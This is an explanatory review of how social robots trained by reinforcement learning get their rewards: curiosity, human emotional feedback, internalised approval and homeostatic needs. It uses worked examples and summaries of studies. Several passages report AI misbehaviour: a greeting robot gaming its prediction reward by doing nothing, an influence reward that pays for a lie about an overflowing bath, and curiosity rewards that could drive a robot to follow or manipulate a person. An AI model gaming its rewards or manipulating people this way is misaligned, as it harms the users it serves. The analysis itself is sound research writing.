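# Motivating social robots: curiosity, human emotional feedback and internalised values

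## Where a social robot's reward can come from

A social robot has a physical body and interacts and communicates with people. Researchers have built them to tutor children, remind older people to take their medicine, coach exercises and serve drinks. Users' preferences differ and change over time, so writing rules for the robot's behaviour by hand takes a lot of labour. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) gives this as a reason to let the robot learn from its interactions instead. The paper surveys reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the robot's decision-making program) learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time.

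The robot's behaviour therefore depends on where its reward comes from. A program that plays a board game can take its reward from the result of the game, but a robot in somebody's kitchen has no such score. Researchers have proposed three substitutes: a reward the robot generates for itself, a reward based on people's reactions, and a learned model of people's approval that the robot can use when nobody is there.

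### Learning from reward

Suppose a home robot is in the kitchen with Ana, who is sitting at the table one evening with a pile of bills. The robot has three *actions*: tell a joke, offer help or stay quiet. The *state* is the situation as the robot represents it, including the hour, the papers on the table and the frown on Ana's face. A *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. After every action, the robot receives a reward, the state changes, and the robot chooses again.

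The robot's goal is a large *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with the later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the joke brings an immediate reward of 2 because Ana laughs, but she loses her place in the sums and the next two steps bring −1 each. The offer of help brings nothing at first, then 1 at each of the next two steps. With γ = 0.9, the joke's return is 2 − 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.29, and the return for helping is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the joke's return is 2 and the return for helping is 0.

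The robot does not know these sums in advance. It keeps a running estimate of them, called a *value*: the return it can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. Q-learning, which Akalin and Loutfi found to be the most common method in social robotics, corrects the estimate after each step:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

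The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the robot valued the joke at 1.0, received a reward of 2, and then reached a state whose best action it valued at −1.9, the bracket comes to 2 − 1.71 − 1.0 = −0.71. With α = 0.1, the joke's value drops to 0.929. Over enough similar evenings, that value settles near 0.29, and the robot starts offering help.

This procedure doesn't check whether the reward was worth pursuing. The source and meaning of a reward are irrelevant to the algorithm, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, but the designer has to consider both.

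### The shortage of ratings

The most obvious source of reward is explicit feedback from the user, meaning evaluations given on purpose, such as a button press, a rating or the words "good robot". Ana could rate the robot after everything it does, but Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024) call it "infeasible" to expect people to give such feedback regularly. Their position paper from Carnegie Mellon University, *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, points out that people may not know what the agent's goal is, in which case they have little reason to comment on its progress. For many non-social tasks, a designer can write down a clear measure of success, such as how accurately a program draws a box around an object in a photograph. A social agent has to learn from signals that are fleeting (a vocal cue that lasts one second), sparse (an eyebrow raised once in disapproval) and dependent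 on context, including cultural norms.

Experience with real robots supports the position paper's argument. In the studies that Akalin and Loutfi collected, human teachers gave feedback less often as training went on, out of boredom or fatigue, and gave more reward than punishment. In one of these studies, by Barraquand and Crowley, trainers caressed Sony's robot dog AIBO to approve of what it did and tapped it to disapprove. The trainers gave less feedback over time, so the researchers had to modify Q-learning to make the dog learn much more slowly when it received no feedback and forget less. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) lists mental load and interruption among the burdens that button presses and comparisons place on raters.

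Mathur and colleagues suggest four lines of work that might help as starting points, but they test none of them. The first is motivation, for which they cite *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004), in which a simulated agent rewarded itself for events it had failed to predict. The second is learning from implicit signals, the reactions people have whether or not an agent is learning from them. The third is value internalisation, in which an agent comes to pursue without supervision what others once had to reward. The fourth is agent memory. A record of past interactions may help an agent learn from social signals, but it supplies no reward of its own.

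### Intrinsic, internal and internalised rewards

Some of the vocabulary for comparing these proposals comes from psychology, and it changed when computing researchers adopted it. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". Extrinsic motivation is doing an activity to obtain a separable outcome. Psychologists often measure the difference by leaving people alone with a task once they have no external reason to do it, and timing how long they continue.

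That test does not work for a reinforcement learner, which has no basis for preferring one action over another without a numerical reward. Computer scientists therefore turned intrinsic motivation into a kind of reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes extrinsic reward as coming from an outside source and concerning the task objective, while intrinsic reward encourages generally useful behaviour such as exploration. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) warns that this usage differs from the psychological one.

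A motive can be internal without being intrinsic, though the two terms are often confused. Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate the difference in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* with a child doing homework. A child who works to escape punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. If the child works because good marks will lead to a dream job, the motive is internal, since nobody else is applying pressure, but it is still extrinsic. Only the child who enjoys the mathematics has an intrinsic motive. For machines, Oudeyer and Kaplan propose a stricter test, drawn from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the robot expected and what it observed, regardless of what the information means. A reward for surprise is therefore intrinsic, but a reward for a full battery is not, because the designer had to specify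 that this reading stands for energy.

Singh and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. They argue that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, so the two kinds cannot be distinguished by where they arise. They ran computer searches for the reward functions that would make simulated agents fittest, and the best ones could produce both intrinsically and extrinsically motivated behaviour. They concluded that rewards differ by degree, in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

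For social robots, the dispute matters most for homeostatic needs, which are internal quantities, such as energy or company, that the robot earns reward for keeping near a set level. These needs are not intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's test, and *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* reports a similar view from Baldassarre, who counts motives rooted in bodily needs as extrinsic. Akalin and Loutfi, however, classify robots with such needs under intrinsic motivation. Their broader usage is more practical for robot builders. It counts a reward as intrinsic if it is computed from the agent's own learning, prediction or internal state, and not given by a task or a person, so it covers both curiosity and homeostatic needs.

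Rewards from people can come from explicit or implicit feedback. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe explicit feedback as "intended to influence the agent". Implicit feedback is a reaction that carries information about the robot's behaviour although the person did not mean to rate it. To keep their data implicit, they told participants only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes" and did not mention teaching.

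Other researchers distinguish explicit from implicit feedback by its form. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats intent and expression as separate dimensions. For expression, it calls feedback "explicit" only if a program can use it directly, such as a score from 1 to 5. Anything that needs a statistical model to interpret it is implicit, including a spoken complaint. Both distinctions are useful if kept separate. If Ana says "good robot", she is rating the robot on purpose, so her feedback is explicit in intent but implicit in form, because the robot needs a decoder, a model that turns the raw sound into an estimate it can use as reward.

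The remaining distinction is between rewards received from a person and those internalised from one. Ryan and Deci describe internalisation as taking in a value or rule, which happens in degrees. A pupil may do homework to avoid punishment, to avoid feeling guilty, or because the subject matters to a career the pupil has chosen. They class even a fully internalised motive as extrinsic, because the activity still serves a further end. They also hold that people must understand the worth of a rule before it becomes their own. Roboticists borrow only the outward result, behaviour that continues without supervision.

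A value estimate alone does not achieve that. If Ana goes on holiday and the reward falls to zero, Q-learning keeps updating and gradually lowers the value of everything she taught the robot. An internal social reward (ISR) model is meant to prevent this. It is a network trained to predict a caregiver's rewards, and it supplies reward while the caregiver is away.

### A robot that "feels good" when someone smiles

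A designer might program the kitchen robot to "feel good" whenever Ana smiles. In a reinforcement learner, this means only that detecting a smile produces a positive reward, say +1. That reward is internal in one sense. Chentanez and colleagues place the component that computes reward inside the "organism" and treat a pat on the head or a word of praise as an outside stimulus that this component converts into reward. But every reward is internal in this sense, so calling the smile reward internal doesn't distinguish it from other rewards.

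The reward for Ana's smile is not intrinsic, because the robot tells the joke to obtain the smile, which is a separable outcome in Ryan and Deci's sense. It also fails Oudeyer and Kaplan's test, because it depends on a certain pattern of pixels meaning "smile". A small change to the program could make the reward intrinsic. The robot could instead earn reward according to how well it had predicted Ana's expression, whether smile or scowl, and this reward would be intrinsic even though it still came from watching her face. Akalin and Loutfi describe a similar robot, built by Qureshi and colleagues, whose reward depended on how well it predicted eye contact, smiles and handshakes. A designer could also let each smile raise an internal level of company, which would make the reward intrinsic in the broad sense but leave it extrinsic in the strict one.

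Whether the smile is explicit or implicit feedback depends on why Ana is smiling. She may be encouraging the robot, laughing at the joke, or smiling at a message on her phone. A smile can also express frustration, as Cui and colleagues note. The robot has not internalised anything, since the reward stops when Ana leaves the room. The programmed good feeling is therefore a reward received from a person, usually through implicit feedback, and it is only as reliable as the robot's reading of the smile.

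### Rewards in working robots

Akalin and Loutfi's survey shows which of these rewards roboticists had used by 2021. It covers only physical robots that interacted with real people, though some of them did part of their training in simulation. Akalin and Loutfi sorted the studies into three groups by how the reward was designed. Their tables contain 24 entries for interactive reinforcement learning, where the reward or guidance comes from a person, with 15 classed as implicit and 9 as explicit. Another 16 entries use the task performance of the robot, the user or both. Only 6 use intrinsic motivation, and most of those rely on homeostatic needs.

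A reward for task performance can be complicated. Keizer and colleagues' robot bartender earned 350 points for serving a customer. It lost 2 points if it had not attended to a customer who was ready to order, 1 point while an order was in progress, and further points for social lapses such as turning to someone else while the customer was still talking.

The families are not sharply separated. Akalin and Loutfi place a joke-telling robot under implicit feedback, although its reward came from spoken verdicts such as "very funny" and the listeners were plainly rating it on purpose. Internalised reward has no family of its own. The closest method is TAMER, which learns a model of a trainer's button presses, and they list it under explicit feedback.

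The choice of reward family can change what the robot does. If the robot tells a joke while Ana is doing her bills, she smiles politely, says a few words and then loses her place. If it offers to help with the bills, which it has never done before, she accepts curtly, without smiling, and finishes early. If it stays silent, she doesn't react. She wanted to be left alone, and at bedtime she presses a button to say so. The table gives invented immediate rewards for each action.

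| Source of reward | Joke | Help | Quiet | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity: error in predicting what happened | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | Help |
| Homeostatic need for company | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 | Joke |
| Implicit feedback: smiles | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Joke |
| Explicit feedback: the bedtime button | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Quiet |
| Task performance: progress with the bills | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Help |
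| Internalised approval, learned in a holiday week | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | Joke |

The last row disagrees with the button because the robot learned its copy of Ana's approval when she was relaxed and enjoyed the jokes.

Akalin and Loutfi suggest combining several kinds of reward, so that the robot still learns something when social cues barely change or a task is unfinished. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a weighted sum as a common way to combine two rewards. If curiosity and smiles have equal weight, helping scores 0.45 and joking 0.40. If curiosity has a weight of 0.4 and smiles 0.6, joking scores higher, with 0.46 to helping's 0.36. Ana wanted the robot to stay quiet, but no weighting of these two rewards would make it do that.

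## Rewarding a robot for curiosity

If Ana ignores the kitchen robot, a reward based on her smiles falls to zero. A curiosity reward doesn't depend on her reaction, so the robot can earn it even in an empty room.

Chentanez and colleagues built such a reward in 2004, though not with social robots in mind. They wanted an agent to learn skills through play, before anyone had set it a task, so that it could use those skills on later tasks.

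### Learning skills in a playroom

Their agent acted in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks and a toy monkey. It could move its eye and hand from object to object, and when both were on the same object it could act on it, for example by flicking the switch or kicking the ball. Pressing the blue block started music and pressing the red one stopped it, but the agent could see the colours only with the light on. The monkey made frightened sounds if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing.

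The designers marked changes in light and sound as *salient*, meaning worth noticing. The first time the agent happened to cause one, the program created a new skill for causing it again. A skill here is a small policy with its own starting states and stopping condition. For example, the skill for turning on the light ends when the light comes on. The agent can use a skill as if it were a single action, and one skill can call others. For each skill, the program also learns a model that predicts how likely the skill is to end in the salient event from a given state.

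The intrinsic reward depends on how badly that model did:

intrinsic reward = τ × (1 − P)

P is the probability the model gave to the event that just happened, and τ is a constant. If nothing salient happens, the reward is zero. When the light first comes on, P is close to 0 and the agent receives nearly the whole of τ. Once the model gives the event a probability of 0.95, the reward is only 0.05τ. The agent therefore repeats an event while it is still surprising, which improves both the skill and the model until little reward is left. Chentanez and colleagues describe the agent at this point as "bored". The reward can return if the same event happens in a state that is new to the agent.

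The agent learned to work the light early and to set off the monkey last. It kept using the light switch long after the switch had stopped earning much reward, because the later skills required it. In a second test, the researchers gave an extrinsic reward only when the monkey cried out, which took a sequence of 14 steps. Averaged over 100 repetitions, an agent with both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards learned the task much faster than one with only the extrinsic reward.

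The playroom contained no people, and the designers chose in advance which events were interesting. Chentanez and colleagues called the domain a "toy" and said that unexpected salient events could not account for much of what makes exploration interesting. Other researchers have used measures that apply to anything a robot can sense.

### Three ways to measure curiosity

The simplest measure is *prediction error*. The robot has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is high when the model gave the actual outcome a low probability:

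reward = −log p(next state | current state, action)

An outcome to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns 4.6.

*Learning progress* is the fall in error over time. The program keeps an older version of the model and tests both versions on the same observations:

reward = error of the old model − error of the new model

*Predictive information* is the mutual information between a robot's past and future sensor states, or how much the past readings reveal about the later ones. If only the latest reading matters, it is

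I = H(Sₜ) − H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the next reading before seeing any others, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the current one. The result is high only if the readings vary a lot and the robot can predict the variation.

Suppose the kitchen robot can look at a blank wall, a television showing static, or Ana. The table gives made-up prediction errors for six looks at each, and the progress since the previous look.

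| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, error | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static, error | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ana, error | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wall, progress | – | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static, progress | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ana, progress | – | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

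A robot rewarded for prediction error will watch the static indefinitely, because the static is unpredictable and the error never falls. Researchers call this the white noise problem. A robot rewarded for improving its predictions gets no reward from the static, so it prefers Ana until the sixth look. By then, Ana still surprises the robot about as often as before, but its predictions of her have stopped improving.

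Predictive information is calculated from the readings, not the errors. The wall always gives the same reading, so both entropies are 0 and so is the result. Static that flips at random between black and white has an entropy of 1 bit, but the last flip doesn't help predict the next, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0. This measure therefore gives no reward for noise either. Suppose Ana faces the robot half of the time and has a 0.9 probability of staying as she is from one step to the next. The entropy of her position is also 1 bit, of which 0.47 remains once the robot has seen her current position. The result is 0.53 bits, and it doesn't fall as the robot gets to know her. However, a warning light that alternates between on and off at every step scores a full bit, which is more than Ana does.

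### Noise and moving agents in simulation

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) compared several curiosity rewards in a simulated room. The curious agent stood in the middle and could only turn, so it saw at most one quarter of the room's activity at a time. The room also contained plain spheres. Some stood still, went back and forth or moved at random. Others behaved more like animals or people, going from object to object, chasing each other, copying each other's movements or playing peekaboo with the agent. The researchers made a regular and a more random version of each of these last four behaviours, giving eight cases.

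In the hardest test, three of the room's four quarters held randomly moving spheres. The agent rewarded for prediction error fixated on the noise in all eight cases, and its model of the room scored on average 0.59 times as well as that of an agent that turned at random. The agent rewarded for the researchers' version of learning progress never fixated on noise and scored 13.79 times as well as the random one.

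The method of computing progress made a large difference. An agent that compared its model with the version from one update earlier also avoided the noise, but in seven of the eight cases it did not focus on anything in particular, because the two versions were often too similar to produce a useful signal. Kim and colleagues instead compared the current model with a slowly moving average of all the earlier ones.

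With that change, the agent turned to the animate spheres early on, although its reward did not refer to them. It then lost interest in them as its predictions became accurate, much as the kitchen robot in the table does with Ana. Unlike a homeostatic need for company, which would build up again after a few hours alone, learning progress returns only if there is something new to learn.

These results make learning progress the better choice for a robot in a house with flickering screens and rustling curtains. But watching a person is much harder than the task in these experiments, where the spheres followed fixed programs and the agent received their positions directly instead of having to find them in a camera image.

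### A robot that learned when to shake hands

In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) applied a prediction-based reward to Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper had four actions: wait, look towards a person, wave and say hello, or hold out its hand for three seconds. A touch sensor on the hand detected whether anybody took it.

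The system had two neural networks. The first used the last eight camera images and Pepper's next action to predict whether each of three events would follow: a handshake, eye contact and a smile. The second learned the value of each action by Q-learning. Its reward was 1 if all three of the first network's predictions were right, 0 if one or two were, and −0.1 if none were.

Pepper earned more when its model predicted correctly, which is almost the reverse of the playroom agent's reward for failed predictions. Pepper's reward is still intrinsic, but it produces a preference for predictable situations, which is not what most people mean by curiosity. It also did not favour pleasant outcomes, since correctly predicting that nobody would smile earned as much as correctly predicting a smile. Qureshi and colleagues chose the three events because they regarded them as signs of a good interaction,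 so they built some social knowledge into what the robot had to predict, but not into what it should prefer.

The training data came from an earlier experiment by the same group, in which Pepper recorded 13,938 interactions over 14 days in public places such as a cafeteria and a department reception. In that experiment, the robot had learned from a direct reward of 1 for a completed handshake, −0.1 for a failed attempt and 0 for anything else. The resulting network served as the comparison.

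To compare them, the researchers collected 560 new situations. For each one, three volunteers looked at the images and the action the network had chosen, and decided whether a person would have done the same. If most disagreed, they picked a better action. The researchers summarised the results as F1 scores, which account for both wrong choices and missed opportunities and have a maximum of 1.

| | Prediction reward | Direct reward | Random actions |
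|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the volunteers (F1) | 0.968 | 0.949 | 0.238 |
| Agreement on waving | 0.967 | 0.812 | 0.186 |
| Agreement on waiting | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.160 |
| Share of offered handshakes that people accepted | 0.514 | 0.481 | 0.170 |

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the prediction reward led to more human-like behaviour. But the overall difference is only 0.019, and it is based on the opinions of three judges who saw the robot's choice before giving their own. The handshake figures come from one day in public for each policy. The experiment does support the claim that a robot can learn to greet people about as well from its own predictions as from a reward for handshakes. This is useful because the robot can check a prediction after every action, whereas the direct reward was nonzero only when the robot offered its hand.

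When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong predictions, Pepper mostly waited. Waving at people or offering them a hand changes what they do next, which makes them harder to predict, so the safest way to be right was to leave them alone. This was reward hacking, because the robot scored well without greeting anyone. Even the best version had no memory of what it had just done. If someone shook its hand and stayed where they were, it offered its hand again, and after a few seconds people stopped responding.

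### How people rated a robot driven by predictive information

Qureshi's volunteers judged single decisions from recorded images. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire instead let people play with a robot and then asked them what they thought of it. The robot was BB8, a small rolling toy made by Sphero and modelled on a *Star Wars* character. It had motion sensors but no camera.

Two networks controlled the robot. One turned the sensor readings into movement and the other predicted the next readings. After each step, a learning rule adjusted the networks to raise the predictive information over the last few readings. With some simplifying assumptions about noise, the quantity for a single sensor comes to

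I = ½ ln(Σ / D)

Σ is the variance of the gap between the actual reading and a forecast made two steps earlier, and D is the variance of the noise added in one step. If Σ is four times D, then I is about 0.69. The rule treats D as beyond the robot's control, so it works by increasing Σ. In practice it amplifies small fluctuations in the robot's movement, so a slight wobble or a nudge from a person can start a new way of rolling.

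In an exploratory study, Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 16 people two versions of the robot for about ten minutes each. Both versions started with the same networks, already shaped by predictive information, but only one kept adapting. Participants rated the adapting robot as warmer but less intelligent, and felt more discomfort with it. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance.

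The researchers blamed the setting for some of the low marks. One side of the table was open, and participants had to stop the robot from rolling off. Because the adapting robot couldn't sense the edge, it headed there more often. The researchers had expected people to think it was approaching them, but only one participant suggested it might be seeking attention. They had also set the robot to adapt very quickly, which made it look erratic.

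*Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2021) reports the follow-up study. The researchers put a foam wall around a circular table and gave participants a wand to nudge the robot with. They told participants only to work out whether the two versions of the robot behaved differently. The robot had no assigned task, so participants could not mark it down for doing one badly. Each of the 24 participants interacted with both versions, for about five minutes each, in balanced order. The table compares the two studies. By convention, an effect size r of .1 is small, .3 is medium and .5 is large.

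| Rating | 2019, 16 people | 2021, 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | r = .32, p = .366 | r = .555, p = .007 |
| Competence | r = .09, p = .798 | r = .003, p = .988 |
| Perceived intelligence | r = .41, p = .244 | r = .075, p = .715 |
| Discomfort | r = .52, p = .141 | r = .217, p = .287 |
| Animacy (how alive it seemed) | r = .141, p = .69 | r = .636, p = .002 |

Participants in the second study rated the adapting robot about 0.8 points higher for warmth on a seven-point scale. They also liked it more (r = .424, p = .038) but saw no difference in competence.

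It is less clear that the intrinsic reward caused this. The adapting robot controlled its two wheels directly, so it could reverse and wobble, while the fixed one used a built-in balancing controller that kept it mostly upright and moving forwards. This difference in control may explain the large difference in animacy, and a robot that seems more alive may also seem friendlier. Scheunemann and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of movement, reactivity and motivation on animacy. They still attribute the warmth mainly to intrinsic motivation, partly because the adapting robot had seemed warmer in 2019 without seeming more alive. But the 2019 difference in warmth was not significant, so it adds little support. A better test would compare this robot with one that adapts just as much for some other reason, which they list as a possible future study.

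It is also unclear what people were responding to when they found the robot friendly, because it had no way of detecting that they were there. Its motion sensors registered a nudge from the wand and a bump against the foam wall in the same way, and its reward did not distinguish them either.

### Rewarding influence over others

One way to make an intrinsic reward depend on other agents is to pay for influencing them. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated agents a weighted sum of the ordinary game reward and an influence reward. To compute the influence of agent k on agent j, the program asks what j would probably have done if k had acted differently:

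influence = D[ p(j's action | k's action) ‖ p(j's action) ]

The second distribution averages over all the actions k might have taken. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. If j would have done the same thing anyway, the influence is zero.

The researchers tested this in two games where agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate, but each can gain by being selfish. Groups with the influence reward collected more in total than groups without it. In one game, an influential agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. The others could therefore tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their own field of view, which gave them a reason to watch it.

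In the first version, the program could look up the other agents' policies, which no robot can do with a person. A later version learned to predict the others' actions by observing them and calculated its influence from those predictions. That version could in principle run on a robot that watches people.

However, a robot can influence people without benefiting them. Suppose there is a 20% chance, averaged over everything the robot might do, that Ana will get up from the table in the next minute. The robot announces that the bath is overflowing, and the chance rises to 80%. The influence reward is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits, whether the bath is really overflowing or the robot made the story up.

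Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in a non-cooperative way, but argue that the danger is smaller when influence passes through messages that the listener can ignore. A listener that cares only about its own game reward will act on a message only if doing so helps it, and a speaker who lies will lose influence over time. Their results fit this argument, since agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more in the game (the correlation was .67 in one game and .34 in the other). But they note that the protection depends on repeated encounters and might not hold in a single one. The listener must also be able to tell afterwards whether the message was true. Ana could check a claim about the bath more easily than a claim that her sister sounded upset on the phone.

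### Would a curious robot be good company?

An appealing argument is that curiosity alone could make a robot sociable. A curious robot looks for new things that it can learn to predict. People provide far more of these than furniture does, so the robot should seek people out and acquire social skills by learning how they behave.

Simulations give conflicting results on the first part of this argument. Kim's agent turned to the animate spheres without being instructed to. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) gave two simulated agents a curiosity reward that was highest when a confident prediction turned out wrong. The agents did not prefer each other's company, except briefly early in training. They moved on a circular track where each could run into the other agent, the other agent's "shadow" or a fixed object. All three produced the same signal, but only a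 meeting between the two agents was felt by both. Human pairs who try this task spend most of their time interacting with each other.

Fernando and colleagues explain that an agent's predictor always has limits, and the agent can learn to find surprises at those limits without anybody's help. It could do so by crossing the fixed object again and again. Kim's result probably differs because both the reward and the surroundings were different. Kim's reward disappeared once there was nothing left to learn, and the alternatives to the animate spheres were either very simple or impossible to predict. A real home has many new things to learn about besides people, such as cupboards, taps and cats.

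The agents on the track did seek each other out when Fernando and colleagues rewarded them for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced. This worked because the agents' rewards matched, which also gave each agent a means of controlling the other. In a further experiment, one agent earned points according to where its partner stood, while the partner's position had no effect on its own reward. The first agent learned to guide the partner to the right half of the track by offering it rewarding interaction. The researchers present this as a way for cooperation to develop. It may be, but an agent rewarded for interaction itself is also easy for others to exploit.

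The second part of the argument, that seeking people out leads to treating them well, has less support. None of these rewards contains a term for what the other party wants. The playroom agent learned to frighten the toy monkey because the sound was hard to produce, and an equally difficult cheerful sound would have brought the same reward. One of Kim's spheres hid when the agent stared at it, and the hiding was another pattern for the agent to learn. If Ana always left the room when a robot rewarded for learning progress followed her, the robot would have a reason to keep following her until it could predict when she would leave.

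A robot rewarded for curiosity should learn to be pleasant if it plans far enough ahead, because annoying people would lose it access to them and to the reward they provide. Pepper faced something like this pressure when people stopped responding to its repeated offers of a hand, but it had no memory with which to learn from it. Even with a memory, a robot would have this incentive only around people who can walk away, and not around someone who cannot leave a bed or a classroom. The same reward would also give the robot a reason to discourage Ana from going out.

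More recent work tends to address one half of the problem at a time. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) found that curiosity roughly halved the training a robot needed to learn actions and language. With curiosity about all its senses, including a voice that gave feedback, the robot reached 85.1% after 60,000 rounds of training, compared with 80.8% after 120,000 rounds without curiosity. This is good evidence that curiosity speeds up learning, but the study did not measure whether people are better off around such a robot.

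*When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) studied how people responded to a robot, though not one with a curiosity reward. While 32 volunteers worked on unfamiliar tasks, it compared a robot that tried to engage them continuously with one that considered their attention and the demands of the task. More interaction did not mean better engagement, and a robot could be intrusive through its words or its physical behaviour. Anyone testing a curious robot would therefore need to ask people whether they wanted its attention, because counting its approaches would not show that.

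## Giving a robot needs that people can meet

Unlike curiosity about Ana, a need for her company returns whenever she is away.

The idea comes from biology. Animals keep quantities such as water and body temperature within a range, which biologists call homeostasis. As Thomaz and Breazeal, in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, explain, a quantity that leaves its range motivates the animal to bring it back. A robot's need has a *level*, which the program raises or lowers as things happen to the robot, and a *set point*, the value the level should have. The *drive* is the distance between them:

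drive = |set point − level|

The reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

reward = drive before − drive after

### A need for company in numbers

Suppose the kitchen robot has a company level between 0 and 1, which starts at its set point of 0.8. The level falls by 5% of its current value for every minute alone and rises by 0.2 each time Ana touches the robot. After six minutes alone, the level is 0.59, the drive has grown to 0.21, and the robot has received small negative rewards totalling −0.21. Ana then pats it on the head. The level rises to 0.79, the drive falls to 0.01 and the reward is 0.20. If she pats it again straight away, the level overshoots to 0.99, the drive rises to 0.19 and the reward is −0.18.

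The robot can therefore have too much company, whereas a fixed reward for each smile is as large for the hundredth smile as for the first. The robot also can't gain reward overall by getting lonely on purpose, because it loses as much when the drive rises as it gains when the drive falls. That protection disappears if the designer counts only the positive rewards, because time alone would then carry no penalty and would leave more drive for Ana to relieve.

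Changing the set point changes the robot's character. In the table, the robot calls Ana whenever its drive reaches 0.2, and she answers each call with one touch.

| | Set point 0.4 | Set point 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a touch when the level is 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Time alone before the first call | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Calls in two hours | 8 | 20 |

### From Kismet to iCub

The best-known early robot with needs was Kismet, an expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s and described in her book *Designing Sociable Robots* (2002). Kismet had drives for company, for stimulation from toys and for rest. When it had too little company, it looked for a person and its face turned sad. When people crowded it, it turned away. Its face gave people a clue to what it needed. The drives directly steered Kismet's behaviour and expressions and did not serve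 as a reward for learning.

In *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, Tanevska, Rea and colleagues (2020) gave a similar need to iCub, a child-sized humanoid with touch sensors on its arms and torso. They called the level "comfort", and it rose when iCub saw a face or felt a touch, and faster with both. When iCub detected nobody, each update multiplied its comfort by 0.998, so it took about 350 updates, or a minute and a half, to fall from the starting value of 50% to 25%.

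iCub had a comfortable range from 25% to 75% instead of a single set point. Below the range, it called for attention. If nobody responded, it withdrew for 20 seconds while the program simulated company to restore its comfort. Above the range, it looked down at its toys and ignored everyone for 20 seconds.

An adaptive version also adjusted its own rates, so that its comfort fell more slowly after too little company and rose more slowly after too much. After two adjustments for neglect, it could go 7.5 minutes alone before calling. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, because the robot adjusted how much company it needed but had no reward and did not learn which actions would bring people over.

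The group had first tried the design on simulated users, who ranged from constantly attentive to completely absent. *Eager to Learn vs. Quick to Complain?* (Tanevska, Rea and colleagues, 2019) varied how fast the robot adapted and how wide its comfortable range was. A "fussy" robot, whose range covered a quarter of the scale, was comfortable 43–56% of the time on average, depending on how fast it adapted. Robots with wider ranges were comfortable 77–81% of the time. Part of this difference follows from the definition of comfort, since a narrow range is easier to leave.

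For the 2020 study, 26 people acted as iCub's caretaker. Each spent 12 minutes with the adaptive robot and 12 minutes with a fixed one that had the same needs but never changed its rates. Half met the adaptive robot first. In the usable data, the robots left their comfortable range 68 times, 66 of them for lack of company. People who started with the fixed robot let this happen significantly more often in that session than in their adaptive one. The adaptive robot's program makes this result likely, because every adjustment delays the next call.

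The participants hardly noticed the difference. When asked which session they preferred, 77% chose the second one, whichever robot they had met in it. They felt closer to iCub after spending time with it, but adaptation did not affect this or how likeable and alive they found it. The researchers had worried that an adapting robot would seem unpredictable, but it did not.

### Learning words for needs

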